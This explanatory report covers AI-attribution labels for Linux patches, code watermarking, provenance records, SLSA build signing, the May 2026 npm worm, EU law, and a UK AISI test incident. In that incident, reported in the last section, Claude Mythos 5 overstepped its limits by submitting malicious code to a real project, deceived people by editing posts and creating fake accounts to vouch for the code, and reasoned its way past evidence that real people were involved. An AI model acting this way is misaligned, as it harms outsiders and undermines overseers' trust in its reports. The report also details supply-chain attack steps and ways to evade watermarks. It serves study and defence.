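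On July 22 Corbet (2026) circulated Brauner's shorter format in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* and asked whether it would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been deleting the attribution lines before applying patches. Torvalds merged the change on August 20 for Linux 7.3. Corbet calls it a "(hopefully) consensus change" in the history of the Linux kernel documentation.

The shorter label gives a reviewer the information Rostedt had needed. It does not address either of Corbet's reasons, since a maintainer in 2030 will not be able to find the patches that one faulty model produced. The old label would have given that maintainer only a partial list, because many contributors left it out, but the search could have started there.

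### The rule now, and a sample message

Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, the line must read `Assisted-by: LLM`, followed by any specialized analysis tools that the contributor used. Ordinary tools, such as compilers and editors, stay out of it. An invented patch for the faulty midpoint function could have this message:

```
lib/midpoint: avoid overflow for large array positions

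midpoint() adds two array positions before halving the sum. If both
are 2^30 or more, the sum does not fit in a signed 32-bit integer
and wraps around to a negative number.

Halve the difference instead and add it to the smaller position.

With 1500000000 as both inputs, the function returned -647483648
before this change and returns 1500000000 after it.

Fixes: 3f1c9a7be204 ("lib/midpoint: add midpoint helper")
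Assisted-by: LLM coccinelle
Signed-off-by: Jane Doe <jane.doe@example.org>
```

The `Fixes` line identifies the commit that introduced the bug. The `Signed-off-by` line records Jane Doe's agreement to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that kernel contributors have signed since 2004. She certifies that she wrote the patch and may release it under the kernel's license, or that she has the right to pass on someone else's work. Kernel developers adopted the certificate after the company SCO sued IBM in 2003, alleging that IBM had put SCO's code into Linux.

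AI agents must not add this line, because only a human can legally give the certificate. A program cannot hold rights in the code, be sued for infringing them or be bound by a promise. The person who signs must review all the generated code, ensure that it meets the license requirements and take full responsibility for it.

The signature establishes who is responsible, but that person usually can't tell whether a model has reproduced someone else's code. Corbet observed that contributors can judge this no better than maintainers can. Rostedt raised the possibility of a court ruling against a model years after the kernel had accepted its code. Ts'o replied that people could already submit code they had no right to, for instance without their employer's permission, and that this had almost never caused trouble.

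The rule also sets out steps for an AI assistant that looks for bugs. Unless the bug is trivial, the assistant must try to write a program that triggers it, and stop if the bug is not real. It must then write a fix, test it and state plainly anything it could not test. It must never submit the result itself; a person always decides whether to do so. These steps give a maintainer something to run, which is often more useful than knowing that a model was involved.

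### A ban and a more detailed label

By August 2025, QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, had adopted a policy that Corbet described as essentially banning contributions written by language models. QEMU uses the same certificate as Linux, but its maintainers reasoned that contributors cannot honestly certify where a model's code came from while the copyright status of its output is unsettled. Linux accepts the signature and leaves the risk with the person who signs. QEMU's policy is more cautious about copyright, but it relies on honesty just as much as Linux's label does, since a contributor can break either rule by hiding the use of a model.

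Konstantin Ryabitsev, who works on the kernel's development tools, uses a more informative label in b4, a tool for handling emailed patches. He has his coding agent list what the model did, for example `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. Under the kernel's rule, a patch gets the same label whether a model translated its message into English or wrote the whole patch. Ryabitsev's categories also depend on contributors' honesty, but reviewers can use them to decide what to check most carefully.

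### Guessing the origin from the code

Without a label, maintainers have to rely on impressions. Kicinski, who co-maintains the kernel's networking code, wrote in August 2026 that a third to a half of the 648 patches his team had merged for the next release seemed to be low-priority, AI-driven work, but he could not give an exact number.

Statistical detection uses measurements of the code to judge whether a machine wrote it. One method trains a classifier on many programs of known origin, so that it learns which features distinguish machine-written code from human-written code. *PromptMark* (Fahad, Fuad and Sakib, 2026) lists typical features, such as how a programmer names variables, writes comments, nests loops and organizes the logic. Another method uses a language model to measure how predictable the code is, because machine-written code tends to be more predictable to such a model.

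All of these features are easy to change. Automatic formatting erases habits of spacing and line length, and renaming variables and deleting comments removes much of the rest. A second model can also rewrite the logic. The kernel's strict coding style already makes everyone's code look alike, and most patches are too short to show a style. Levin's patch changed a few lines in a file where other people had chosen the names years earlier. Some people also pick up the habits of the models they work with, which makes their code harder to distinguish from a model's.

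### Watermarks in variable names

A watermark is a hidden pattern that the producer deliberately puts into the code, so a detector doesn't have to guess the code's origin from its style. Most methods use a secret key to mark some fragments of text as preferred, then make the model more likely to pick them wherever several fragments would do. This requires access to the model's internals, and code offers fewer such choices than prose because the programming language's grammar dictates many of the fragments.

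PromptMark works through instructions alone, so it can be used with commercial models:

1. It takes the 10 to 12 letters that most often begin names in human-written Python and uses a secret key to choose some of them as the green list.
2. It tells the model to start variable names and comments with green letters where it can. If S is green and T is not, the model might call a variable `sum_value` instead of `total`.
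3. It tests the program and measures the watermark. If either falls short, it asks the model to try again.
4. To check a program later, it counts the names and comments that start with a green letter and calculates how likely that count would be by chance.

Suppose 60% of names in ordinary code start with a green letter. At least 28 of 30 names in a program would then do so by chance about once in 21,000 programs. Changing the indentation does not change the count. If someone renames half the names without regard to the list, about 23 still match, and a count at least that high occurs by chance in one program in 23. Renaming all of them lowers the count to about 18, the same as in unmarked code. A patch with only five new names is weak evidence even if all five match, because that happens by chance once in 13.

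On short Python exercises written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, Fahad and colleagues report a score of about 0.90 to 0.98. The score is the chance that the detector rates a marked program as more likely to be marked than an unmarked one, so guessing would score 0.5. In most configurations, the detector found over 90% of the marked programs and wrongly flagged 1% to 5% of the unmarked ones. The code still worked as intended in about 90% of cases.

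Even these error rates would be a problem on a mailing list. If a third of the 648 networking patches carried the watermark, a detector that flagged 90% of the watermarked patches and 5% of the others would lead to 194 correct accusations and 22 false ones. If only 5% of the patches carried it, there would be 29 correct accusations and 31 false ones.

The watermark also depends on cooperation, because contributors who want to hide their use of a model can choose one without a watermark. The green letters appear in the model's instructions, so anyone who gets the model to reveal them could avoid the pattern or forge it in handwritten code. Watermarks therefore suit a company that wants to find its own machine-written code better than a project that suspects strangers of hiding theirs.

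### What a full record would hold

A watermark that survives shows only that a marked model probably wrote the code. A generation record made at the time can answer more questions:

| Field | What it would hold | What it is needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version and random settings | Finding all code affected by a fault in one model |
| Instructions | The prompts, and the files the model could read | Seeing what someone asked for and whether the model had code to copy |
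| Earlier candidates | Each version, its parent and the time | Finding the step that introduced an idea or a bug |
| Evaluator | Its code, test data and hardware | Judging whether a high score meant anything |
| Results | Scores, failed checks and error messages | Repeating the tests and comparing the outcomes |
| Human edits | Differences between the model's output and the merged code | Separating the machine's work from the engineer's |
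| Reviewer | A name, a date and what that person read or ran | Knowing whom to ask |
| Hash | The hash of the finished file | Tying the record to the code in use |

Google's commercial version of AlphaEvolve records much of this automatically. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, the service stores each candidate's source code, parents, scores and creation time, along with a short generated summary of the change. It also stores the problem description, the background material and the models used. The evaluator, however, runs on the customer's computers and returns only scores and comments. The documented settings have no field for the evaluator's code or for the person who approved the result, so customers must record both themselves. An auditor with only Google's database could not have found an error like Sakana's, where a faulty evaluator produced excellent scores.

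Coding assistants need a different design because they have no such database. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (Santos, 2026) presents a tool that an assistant can call. For each step, the tool saves the prompt, the change to the code, a hash and the time. It can also publish the hash on a blockchain, a public ledger whose past entries nobody can secretly change. Outsiders can then check that a record existed at a certain time and that its owner has not altered, reordered or deleted it since.

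The log cannot prove that a record was true in the first place. A developer could write a function by hand, invent a prompt for it and publish the prompt's hash. Santos acknowledges this and recommends combining the log with other controls, such as software that signs each prompt as it captures it. Signed build records, which cover the later steps from source code to finished program, have the same limit. The evidence for the tool is thin so far, with 14 entries on a test network and one set of measurements by its author.

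*AuditCoder* (Huang, Zhou and Lyu, 2026) addresses a different gap. A saved conversation rarely shows which lines of a program carry out which part of the plan. The system divides a task into numbered parts before any code exists, gives each part a written contract, and assigns every piece of code to exactly one part. In a program about travel passes, for example, one part tracks which days a seven-day pass covers. When a checker found that this part dropped the first day too early, the system could rewrite that part and leave the others alone.

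In a test on 200 programming problems, an average of 97.25% of the final records had entries in all four audited fields: the code, its contract, the sources of its inputs and its checks. Keeping these records did not make the programs worse. AuditCoder solved 89% of the problems, compared with 87% for CodeSim, a leading system without such records. But a filled-in field may still be wrong. A language model assessed the individual parts, and only the whole program was run, so a reviewer who sees "checked" beside one part needs to know which kind of check it was.

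### Why rerunning the prompt is not enough

A company that saves only its prompt can soon lose the ability to repeat a search if questions arise. According to Google's documentation, AlphaEvolve's default model changed on June 30, September 29 and October 26, 2026. A customer who ran a search in May without choosing a model used Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stored settings do not name the model, though the customer can work it out from the date. AlphaEvolve no longer accepts that model for new searches.

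Keeping the same model would not be enough either. The model's output is partly random. In a search for fast code, measured times also vary slightly from run to run, and this can change which program the search picks as the next parent. An assistant also draws on everything earlier in its session, which the last prompt alone would leave out. The kernel's rule recommends writing a fix in the same session that found the bug, because the model then still has its reasoning available.

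A rerun is also hard to interpret as a check on the developer's account. The model may make different choices even if the account is true, and a match may be a coincidence because a short function can often be written in only a few natural ways. Running the saved code through the saved evaluator is a much better test and doesn't require the model.

### Privacy, secrecy and storage

Storage is the smallest of the costs. AlphaEvolve allows up to 100,000 candidates in a search, and Google recommends no more than 5,000 lines for each. At 40 characters a line, the largest search would take up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Santos estimates that a typical change by an assistant is about 2 kilobytes, so 10,000 changes would need 20 megabytes. He estimates that publishing the hashes of those 10,000 changes one by one would cost $18 to $35, and that batching them would be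 about 200 times cheaper.

Privacy and secrecy are harder problems. A session log may contain passwords, customer data, plans for unreleased products or a description of an unfixed security hole. An employer can also see from it how often an engineer asked for help and with what. Santos's tool puts the full records on a public file network, where they can't be reliably withdrawn, so he considers an automatic scan for secrets essential before any real use, though his prototype doesn't include one. For private code, he recommends encrypting the records first.

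A company can reduce these risks by keeping the full record private and publishing only its hash beside the commit. If a dispute arises, it can show the record to an auditor, who checks it against the hash. This would also have suited the kernel developers whose model names were secret. But if the company refuses to open the record or loses it, outsiders learn only that a file existed on a certain date.

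`Assisted-by: LLM` is enough for a corrected typo. An algorithm found by search that nobody fully understands needs the full record, because its evaluator and earlier versions may be the only way to explain why it is written as it is.

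## Signed build records and the package worm of May 2026

A kernel contributor types the `Assisted-by` line by hand, and nobody can check whether it is true. Records of how source code becomes a finished program are harder to fake because the build service can write and sign them. But in May 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of popular JavaScript packages, each with a genuine signed record.

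The record followed SLSA, an industry standard for what a build record must contain and how well a build service must protect it. SLSA uses in-toto, a general format for signed statements. Most open-source projects sign their statements with Sigstore, a free service that also keeps a public log of signatures.

### From commit to installed package

Suppose Jane Doe publishes the faulty midpoint function on npm, the main public collection of JavaScript packages. Her source code is on GitHub, and GitHub Actions, a service that runs builds, makes each release:

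1. Doe merges a change into the main branch. Git, the version-control program, names the new commit by its hash, so any alteration would change the name.
2. GitHub Actions starts a temporary computer, the runner, which follows a file of instructions called a workflow. It fetches the commit, installs the packages that the code depends on, runs the tests and packs the result into one file.
3. GitHub gives the runner an identity token, a short-lived signed message that names the repository, the branch and the workflow.
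4. The build writes a provenance statement containing the file's hash and creates a new pair of keys. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for ten minutes, that ties the public key to the workflow.
5. The build signs the statement and discards the secret key. Sigstore adds the signature to its log.
6. npm accepts a token of the same kind in place of a password, an arrangement called trusted publishing, and stores the package with its statement.
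7. A user's computer downloads both, recalculates the hash, and checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry. It should also compare the repository and build service with the ones the user expects.

Doe never has to keep a long-term signing key that a thief could steal. The certificate is valid for only ten minutes, but the log shows that the signature dates from that time. Sigstore combines the hashes of the log's entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash covers the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash. A user needs only about 30 other hashes to confirm that an entry is in a log of a billion.

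The SLSA specification lists what the statement holds:

| Field | What it holds | For the midpoint package |
|---|---|---|
| `subject` | Name and hash of the finished file | midpoint 1.0.1 and its hash |
| `buildType` | The kind of build, which determines how to read the rest | A GitHub Actions workflow |
| `externalParameters` | Settings that people outside the build service control | Repository, branch and workflow file |
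| `internalParameters` | Settings that the build service chose (optional) | Type of runner |
| `resolvedDependencies` | Files the build fetched, as far as the service knows | The commit's hash |
| `builder` | The build service that the user has to trust | GitHub's hosted runners |
| `metadata` | Run number, start time and finish time | Run 4127, 14:02 to 14:05 |
| `byproducts` | Other files worth keeping for an investigation | The build log |

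Every entry could be accurate although the function is faulty, because the standard explicitly leaves out the quality of the code.

### Build levels

SLSA grades build services. At Level 1, there is a statement of how the package was built, but anyone could forge it. At Level 2, a hosted service generates and signs the statement, so a user can detect any change to the package after the build. At Level 3, the service must also stop one build from influencing another and keep its signing secrets away from the project's own build steps.

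Level 3 matters because a build runs a lot of code that the project's developers did not write, including the test tools and any scripts in the packages it installs. At Level 2, one bad component could interfere with everything else on the runner. The grade covers only one package, so a Level 3 package may depend on packages that have no provenance. The scheme's designers allowed this because they thought that requiring the same level throughout would block progress.

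### Where the record begins

None of the standard fields names a model, a prompt or a human reviewer. A vendor may add its own fields, such as `examplebuilder_isCodeReviewed`, the specification's example. But software must ignore added fields it doesn't recognize, so they wouldn't change the result of most users' checks. A company could also put a full generation record in a separate signed in-toto statement tied to the same hash. Outsiders' tools could check that record automatically only if people first agreed on its fields.

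The gap exists because SLSA defines source code as something "directly authored or reviewed by persons". The standard does not trace the supply chain further back than source code. Its definition covers a function that Doe wrote, or one that Claude wrote and she read, but not the parts of Bun's Rust code that no person wrote or read.

A company could instead treat code generation as a build. The prompt would be an external parameter, the model and the files it read would be dependencies, and the log of earlier candidates would be a byproduct. The existing format could then hold most of a generation record. But one of the format's two stated purposes is to let other people rebuild the artifact, and running the same prompt again usually gives different code.

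Version 1.2 of the standard added a second set of levels, for source code. SLSA's *Source* requires a version-control system at Level 1 and a permanent history with signed evidence of who changed what at Level 2. At Level 3, the platform must continuously enforce the organization's own rules. At Level 4, two "trusted persons", defined as humans, must agree to every change to a protected branch.

Sasha Levin's unlabelled kernel patch would have met the two-person rule, because Levin submitted it and Steve Rostedt accepted it, but both missed the deleted marker. The rule also gives developers a reason to hide an agent's work. Two people must approve code that an agent submits from its own account, while a developer who submits the same code under her own name needs only one other reviewer.

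Organizations may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from review. The standard's examples are programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. The standard requires that no single person be able to change the robot's code or identity. That condition suits a conventional program, but a language model's behavior also depends on the text it reads, which the definition of a trusted robot does not mention. Each platform chooses the format of its source records, so it could include the model's name but doesn't have to.

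### Six minutes on May 11

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building websites. One of them, `@tanstack/react-router`, has more than 12 million weekly downloads, according to figures from the security company Socket cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

The worm that hit TanStack is a variant of Shai-Hulud, which Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* dates to September 2025. The original stole a developer's npm token, looked up every package the token could publish, and released infected versions of them. Each earlier wave had begun with a stolen credential, but in May the attackers, a group that calls itself TeamPCP, got in through TanStack's build process.

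TanStack's security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), and SLSA (2026) agree on how the attack happened. TanStack had a minor workflow that measured the size of its code. It ran automatically on proposed changes, even from strangers, with the main repository's privileges. The attacker proposed a change, and the workflow executed the attacker's code.

That code planted altered files in a cache, where builds keep downloaded packages to save time. GitHub let the size-measuring workflow share this cache with the workflow that made TanStack's releases. About eight hours later, according to Akamai, a TanStack developer merged a legitimate change, which started a release. The release build loaded and ran the altered files. The attacker's code then read the identity token from the runner's memory and used it to sign packages and publish them directly to npm.

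Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attacker released 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026), the report from the security company that found the attack, examines one of the workflow runs. The tests in that run had failed, so the workflow skipped its publishing step, but the packages appeared on npm anyway.

TanStack stated that "the npm publish workflow itself was not compromised", according to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026). This is true of the workflow's instructions, which nobody had changed, but the runner executing them was also running the attacker's code.

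### What users saw, and how far it spread

A developer who installed one of these versions saw the usual package name, a slightly higher version number and the usual publisher. The provenance statement that Kurmi reproduces lists TanStack's real repository, its main branch, its release workflow, GitHub's hosted runner and a real run number.

The tampering was visible in the package's contents. One package had grown from 101 files to 124 and from 190 to 905 kilobytes. Most of the added size came from a single file of scrambled code that was missing from the package's list of contents. This code ran during installation and collected keys for cloud services, GitHub and npm. The component that launched it was designed to fail afterwards, so npm removed that component and left no trace of it in the installed files. If the victim maintained packages, the worm published infected versions of those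 too.

An outside researcher spotted the attack within 20 minutes, according to traeai's *Postmortem*, a copy of TanStack's account. If downloads were spread evenly, `@tanstack/react-router` would have had about 12,000 every ten minutes. It probably caused far fewer infections than that, because many projects stay on a fixed older version until someone updates it. TanStack advised treating any computer that had installed an affected version that day as compromised.

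The worm soon reached packages from the automation company UiPath, Mistral AI and the OpenSearch project. In *Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, Silva counted 373 malicious versions under 169 npm package names. Less than a quarter of the versions were TanStack's. Other counts differ slightly because the trackers updated their lists at different times. Kurmi's list also includes two packages on PyPI, the Python equivalent of npm.

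In a later wave the same month, the attackers used one maintainer's account to publish 639 malicious versions of 323 packages, most of them belonging to AntV, a set of tools for drawing charts. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Pushes Malicious AntV npm Packages via Compromised Maintainer Account* (2026) reports that more than 2,500 public GitHub repositories carried the worm's marker. The worm created these repositories in its victims' accounts to store stolen data when it couldn't send the data out another way, so their number is a rough minimum for the number of victims.

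Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the companies affected on May 11. The security firm Mandiant began an investigation on June 1 and found no evidence that the attackers had tampered with code delivered to customers.

### What the signatures still proved

The packages' signatures were genuine, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only SLSA Level 2. Kurmi and several news reports described the packages as carrying valid Level 3 provenance, which the SLSA project disputed. GitHub had let one build alter another's cache and had let a build's own steps access the signing identity, both of which Level 3 forbids. A service that met Level 3 would have prevented the cache attack, so it is dangerous to accept a claimed level without checking the service behind it.

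A user who checked a malicious TanStack package could still correctly conclude that:

- the file was exactly the one that the signer had signed;
- the signer held a token that GitHub had issued to TanStack's release workflow on the main branch;
- the signature dated from the short period when the certificate was valid.

The statement accurately identified the source code used in the run, but the attacker's code determined the output. The user therefore could not conclude that the workflow's own steps had made the file, that its contents came from the named commit, that the tests had passed or that anyone at TanStack had meant to release it.

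An impostor who registers a similar package name cannot obtain a statement that names TanStack's repository, and neither can a thief who has only a maintainer's npm password. This protects users only if their tools reject versions without the expected statement.

Checking for the expected repository and build service would not have helped on May 11, because both were correct. Source Level 4 would not have helped either, because the malicious code never entered TanStack's main branch. In its analysis, the project suggests watching for packages that appear during a failed run. Both malicious runs had failed, so such a monitor could have detected the attack within minutes, but a more careful attacker could avoid detection by letting the run finish normally.

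If the build is reproducible, a stronger check is for someone else to rebuild the named commit and compare the result with the published package. A clean build of TanStack's code would not have contained the large scrambled file. The rebuilders must use separate systems, or one attack could compromise them all. The comparison also won't detect malicious code that an attacker gets into the source itself, because every rebuild will reproduce it.

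### Repairs and further attacks

GitHub, which owns npm, has since closed parts of this route. According to GitHub, changes from June 2026 give workflows triggered by outsiders read-only access to the shared cache and stop its standard download step from fetching strangers' code in the riskiest situations. Staged publishing, introduced in May, holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. This would have stopped the TanStack releases even after the attacker had the token, but each project has to switch it on.

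Other changes protect the people who install packages. Version 12 of npm no longer runs installation scripts by default, and since July Dependabot has waited three days before proposing a newly released version. That delay is ample for an attack that researchers notice in 20 minutes, but less useful against malicious code that nobody notices for a month.

The attacks continued after these changes. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of one package on August 28, all with valid provenance. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

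### AI tools as suppliers

The May worm also spread through software for building AI applications. The infected packages included Mistral AI's libraries for JavaScript and Python, which connect programs to the company's models, and a Python package from Guardrails AI. Anyone who builds on an outside company's model also depends on packages like these.

The worm also searched for the credentials of AI tools and added itself to the startup settings of Claude Code, so it ran again each time the developer opened the assistant. Akamai found that removing the infected package did not undo this change. Coding assistants routinely run commands with the developer's permissions, so unusual activity is less conspicuous there. The worm could wipe the user's files if the victim revoked a stolen GitHub token, so victims had to remove the worm before revoking the token.

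When the worm committed stolen data to GitHub, it listed claude@users.noreply.github.com as the author. Git lets anyone enter any name and address there. The worm presumably posed as Claude because Claude's commits are now common enough to attract little attention. Kernel maintainers had worried about the reverse, people passing off a model's code as their own. Authorship labels therefore need signatures whether they name an AI or a person.

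The package attacked in August, OpenAPI React Query Codegen, is a conventional program that generates code for using a web service from a description of that service. If a tampered generator added harmful code to its output, a developer might commit the result as her own source code. The finished product would then have valid provenance pointing to her legitimate repository. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a similar danger in 1984: a compiler that secretly inserts a back door into the programs it compiles. A tampered coding assistant could do the same, and its output varies so much that comparing it with a clean copy's output would reveal little.

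Language models also create an opening for attackers by inventing package names. Suppose a developer asks for a safer midpoint function, and the model recommends installing `midpoint-safe`, which doesn't exist. The installation fails. But if models repeatedly invent the same name, an attacker can register a malicious package under it, and the next developer who follows the recommendation will install that package.

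Provenance offers little protection here. The attacker can build the package from a public repository on a Level 3 service, and the signed statement will correctly identify that repository. Users can compare a well-known package's repository with the project's real address, but they have nothing to compare this one with because the name came from the model. SLSA lists packages with deceptively similar names as a threat that the standard does not directly address.

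The new package's age, number of users and publisher's history are better clues, although an attacker can fake some of them. A company can also limit its assistants to a list of approved packages. This matters most for agents that install software by themselves, since no person is there to notice that a package is suspiciously new.

### What European law requires

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program, usually with their versions and suppliers. The SLSA project compares this list to the ingredients label on food, and its own standard to the safety rules that make the label believable. After May 11, a company with complete lists could have searched them for the 84 bad versions instead of inspecting each of its products.

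The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to have such a list for hardware and software sold in the EU. Under the text adopted in October 2024, this requirement applies from December 11, 2027. The list must be in a common machine-readable format and cover at least the "top-level dependencies", the components that a product uses directly. Manufacturers don't have to publish it, but the authorities can ask to see it.

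This minimum would miss part of the TanStack attack. A website that uses `@tanstack/react-router` also receives its dependency, `@tanstack/router-core`. Both had malicious versions, but a list of top-level dependencies could leave out `@tanstack/router-core`. The list also describes the finished product and not the tools that made it, so it could omit an infected testing tool that steals the company's keys.

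The Act's reporting duties started earlier, on September 11, 2026, and cover products already on the market. Once a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning to the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Severe security incidents, including those that put malicious code into a product, have the same first two deadlines, but the final report is due a month after the notification. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

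Open-source developers who don't supply their software commercially are mostly exempt, so the duties fall on companies that build it into their products. These companies must take due care in choosing the components. None of this requires a record of how the code was written. A bill of materials for a product that contains libc++ would list the library and its version, but not AlphaDev.

The Act covers products that a company supplies to others in the course of business, so it doesn't cover AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule as long as Google uses Borg only in its own data centers. Cloud providers have separate duties under another EU law, the NIS2 directive, which covers the security of their supply chains but doesn't itself require a bill of materials.

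The Act can cover code that never leaves a company's servers. If a product needs a remote service to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer developed that service, the service counts as part of the product, so a phone app's server program can fall under the Act. The definition doesn't mention the infrastructure underneath, such as the scheduler that chooses a machine for that program.

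## An AI agent that submitted malicious code to a real project

The attackers behind the May worm used a stolen token to publish code in other people's names. Two months later, an AI agent asked the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code and supported the request with fake accounts it had created. The maintainer refused. The agent ran on Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organizations, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its investigators found no resulting real-world harm.

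### What happened in the test

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to find a protected piece of data. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. The agents had internet access, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber work so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had not been clear with earlier models that they needed such an instruction.

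Agents took 19 actions against real people or organizations across 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run.

The worst run lasted 34.5 hours. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that after the intended methods failed, Mythos 5 found that a machine in the simulated network regularly contacted GitHub, and mistook an unrelated project there for part of the exercise. It proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests, creating fake identities* describes how one fake account then claimed to have reviewed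 the code and found no malware, and another thanked it for the independent review. The maintainer still refused the change, and the run ended when time ran out.

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic leaving a test system and stopped the evaluation within an hour. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs those tests. It had resumed most of its testing by October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

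Willison called it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI accepts that its choices contributed. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation.

### Replaying the run

AISI (2026) and Anthropic published separate follow-up investigations on October 23. Both organizations restarted the recorded run from chosen points and changed the information available to the model.

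A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the history with a summary. Here, the summary described real people as personas in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, corrected that wording and restarted the run from the point just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. A simulator without internet access answered the model's commands, so the replays could not hurt anyone. They ran 225 replays per model, 25 for each number of added statements.

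When the team added about four statements, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. Yet it kept attacking at the same rate, including in all 25 replays with 16 statements. When the team also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued the attack in 3 of 25 replays.

The team also asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and identified 15 kinds of bad argument in its answers. In 90% of the answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI agent, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. In 83%, it counted the mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's public profile against them. In 12%, it treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a simulated world, although the year was 2026.

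All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task. They had no access to the training data and describe their evidence for this cause as indirect.

The false summary matters for provenance because an agent's notes are part of its generation record. An auditor who relied on them would have read that this was an exercise against invented people. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that Anthropic had found the same problem in an earlier incident, where its after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior because the model's stated reasoning justified it.

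When Anthropic replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Adding a warning to the model's notes before the attack began, saying that real people could be harmed, cut that rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, or 5% when Anthropic inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real, Infobae reported. Anthropic calls this "momentum" because the model's own progress notes made the plan look already approved.

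In AISI's replays, statements that the maintainer was a real person did not change the attack rate, and only the explicit "DO NOT ATTACK" section lowered it. Anthropic's early warning about harm to real people lowered the rate sharply without such an order. The difference is probably due to timing, since AISI added its statements when the malicious change was ready to submit, long after the agent had committed to the plan.

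### Newer models and a disagreement

To find out whether the July run was a one-off, AISI wrote 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent was stuck on a security challenge and could attack an outsider to make progress on it.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason given in runs that stopped short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
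| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column makes GPT-5.5's zero less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that stops at an obstacle may continue if the obstacle is removed. Opus 4.8 might have scored higher if it hadn't run out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs.

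Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look much better, but they also recognized more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to better alignment (how reliably a model acts as its makers intend). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the main disagreement between the two investigations as whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. AISI's caution seems right until somebody measures the newer models in conditions they can't tell from ordinary work. GPT-6 Astra has a related problem. It correctly stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may not reflect what it would do on a real network.

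Anthropic stated that its internal systems would have flagged the July behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. AISI's team, however, warns that reasoning of this kind makes monitoring harder. Both can be true, since monitoring the model's actions may work where relying on its explanations fails. Because the two organizations had discussed their findings, AISI has shared the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

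### One operator, several names

Most open-source maintainers never meet the people who send them code, so they rely on a contributor's past work and on what other contributors write about a change. Suppose a careless reviewer approves a malicious change one time in ten. Three independent reviewers like this would all approve it one time in a thousand. If one operator controls all three accounts, they will approve it every time, and the second and third approvals add no evidence that the change is safe. Security researchers call this use of several accounts by one operator a Sybil attack.

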